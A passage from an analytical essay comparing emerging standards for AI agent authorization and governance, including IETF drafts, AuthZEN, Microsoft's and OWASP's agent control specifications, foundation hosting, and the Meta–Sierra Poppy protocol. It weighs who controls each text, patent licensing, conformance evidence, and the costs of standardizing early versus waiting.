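Schrock's drafts show how one document can depend on another. *The Action Evidence Boundary for Consequential Agent Effects* (Schrock, 2026) sets out the steps a service should take before it carries out an action. To conform, a service must use Schrock's action identifier and a third component from the same family of drafts, which Schrock's company, EMILIA Protocol, develops. But the service can keep its existing tokens and credentials.

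Kroehl, who works for CryptoKRI, based the authorization envelope on a system in production since March. This counts in its favour because the design has been used in practice. But the sample credential takes its vocabulary from one website, moltrust.ch, and checks for revocation there too. Although other issuers could use their own address for revocation, they would still want the vocabulary hosted somewhere neutral before they relied on it.

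The draft that WIMSE adopted came from a broader group of organizations. According to Kasselman and colleagues, its six authors worked for Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta. Since adoption, they have needed the working group's agreement to change the draft.

| Text | Who can change it | Licence and patents | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| AuthZEN's Authorization API 1.0 | The OpenID Foundation's working group and members | Contributors promise not to assert certain patents against implementers | Final text; certification plan in draft |
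| Microsoft's Agent Control Specification | Microsoft | MIT, which doesn't mention patents | Beta; Microsoft's own conformance tests |
| The Agent Control Standard | Its contributors, under OWASP since September | MIT at launch | Preview; adapters for three frameworks |
| Schrock's and Kroehl's drafts | Their authors | IETF terms | Schrock links to test cases; Kroehl cites one production system |
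| The WIMSE draft | The working group | IETF terms | Builds on standards already in use |

Patents matter most to framework makers, who would have to build the format into their products. Under the Apache 2.0 licence, contributors expressly license the patents that their contributions need, so the Agent Control Standard lost an explicit patent licence when it switched to MIT. A court might infer a patent licence from the MIT licence anyway, but a framework maker's lawyers would probably prefer an explicit one. The IETF requires participants to disclose relevant patents they know about, but not to license them.

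Conformance tests are weak evidence of neutrality when the same people wrote the specification and the software, as at Microsoft. A stronger test would be for a team that had never spoken to those people to build an engine from the text and compare its verdicts with Microsoft's. Saha's draft shows the value of this, because a faulty implementation revealed that the rule for writing amounts needed restating.

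### Foundations

In Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit*, the toolkit's creator, Imran Siddique, wrote that agent governance was too important for any single vendor to control and that Microsoft hoped to move the project to a foundation. The company was in contact with OWASP's agent security initiative, the Coalition for Secure AI, and LF AI & Data, part of the Linux Foundation. In June, the toolkit's documentation still described the specification as source code that belonged to the toolkit.

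OWASP has already accepted the other ACS. That could make OWASP the natural place to combine the two, or it could give Microsoft a reason to choose another organization.

The Linux Foundation also has an obvious claim to control the standard, because it hosts both MCP and A2A. At the Vienna meeting, Sam Betts mentioned that the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation was working on a taxonomy, a shared set of terms for agents, and hoped the IETF would adopt it. A taxonomy could stop people from using "agent" or "tool" in different senses, but it wouldn't by itself define a verdict or what a runtime should do when a check crashes.

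Google has gone further with its Agent Payments Protocol, which covers purchases by agents. Biometric Update's *FIDO Alliance to start work on interoperable standards for agentic commerce* reports that Google is transferring ownership of the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys. Large vendors still have plenty of influence in the alliance. People from Google, OpenAI and CVS Health chair its group on agent authentication, and people from Mastercard and Visa chair the one on payments. But no one company can change the protocol alone. CVS Health, a pharmacy chain, has more in common with the shop than with an agent vendor, and the groups working on hooks would benefit from a few more members like it.

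### The cost of moving early and the cost of waiting

At the Vienna meeting, Stephen Farrell argued for waiting. He was concerned that the authorization information agents would pass around was very complicated, and that nobody had yet shown systems could handle it safely. He suggested that the IETF let others produce a proof of concept and then decide which gaps to fill. Grace Rachmany added that what the organizers called fragmentation could also be early experimentation.

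MCP is a good example of the danger. Maxwell Gerber told the meeting that the protocol's next version would remove its built-in sessions and the header that identified them. If a standards body had tied approvals to that session identifier in the spring, every company that followed the standard would have had to rebuild its approvals within months. This is a reason not to standardize details that agent developers are still changing, such as sessions, memory and planning. It is a weaker reason not to standardize AuthZEN's four fields, which didn't depend on MCP's sessions.

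Suhas Nandakumar, replying as an implementer, described dozens of agent frameworks, each with its own transport, and custom code to connect every pair. Thirty frameworks would have 435 possible pairs. That number overstates the work for authorization, where each framework needs only one connection to a decision point, but companies are already paying for some of this code while the standards bodies are still discussing the problem.

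Waiting can also give one company's design time to become hard to replace. MCP began as one company's protocol, and by the time the Linux Foundation hosted it, any rival would have had to persuade many users to switch. Something similar may be happening with hooks. Docker's `pre_tool_use` already closely resembles Claude Code's `PreToolUse`. If other runtimes converge on the same pattern, Anthropic's design could become the common interface without anyone approving it as a standard. They might also copy Claude Code's default of continuing when a check crashes, which a standards body would have had a chance to question.

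Companies can move much faster than the IETF. In October, Meta and Sierra, a customer service AI company, announced the Personal Agent Protocol, or Poppy, which a customer's own agent uses to identify itself to a business. PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra’s Poppy Lets Customers Set Limits for AI Agents* reports a live demonstration, with OpenAI, Visa and 33 others as design partners. According to The Paypers' *Meta and Sierra develop AI agent protocol*, the partners had not yet published version 0.1 of the specification. The IETF's DAWN group has allowed about 14 months from its charter to the submission of a protocol. At the same pace, an IETF authorization group chartered in early 2027 would submit one in spring 2028.

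Poppy builds on OAuth, an existing standard, and its backers want businesses to keep control over what agents do. But in the first design, the customer chooses between read-only and write access. An agent with write access could request a 50-dollar refund or a 5,000-dollar one under the same permission. Limits on specific actions may be added later. If thousands of shops connect to Poppy before those limits exist, each will have to enforce its own refund limit, and the companies that wrote the first version will have a head start in deciding how agents describe a refund.
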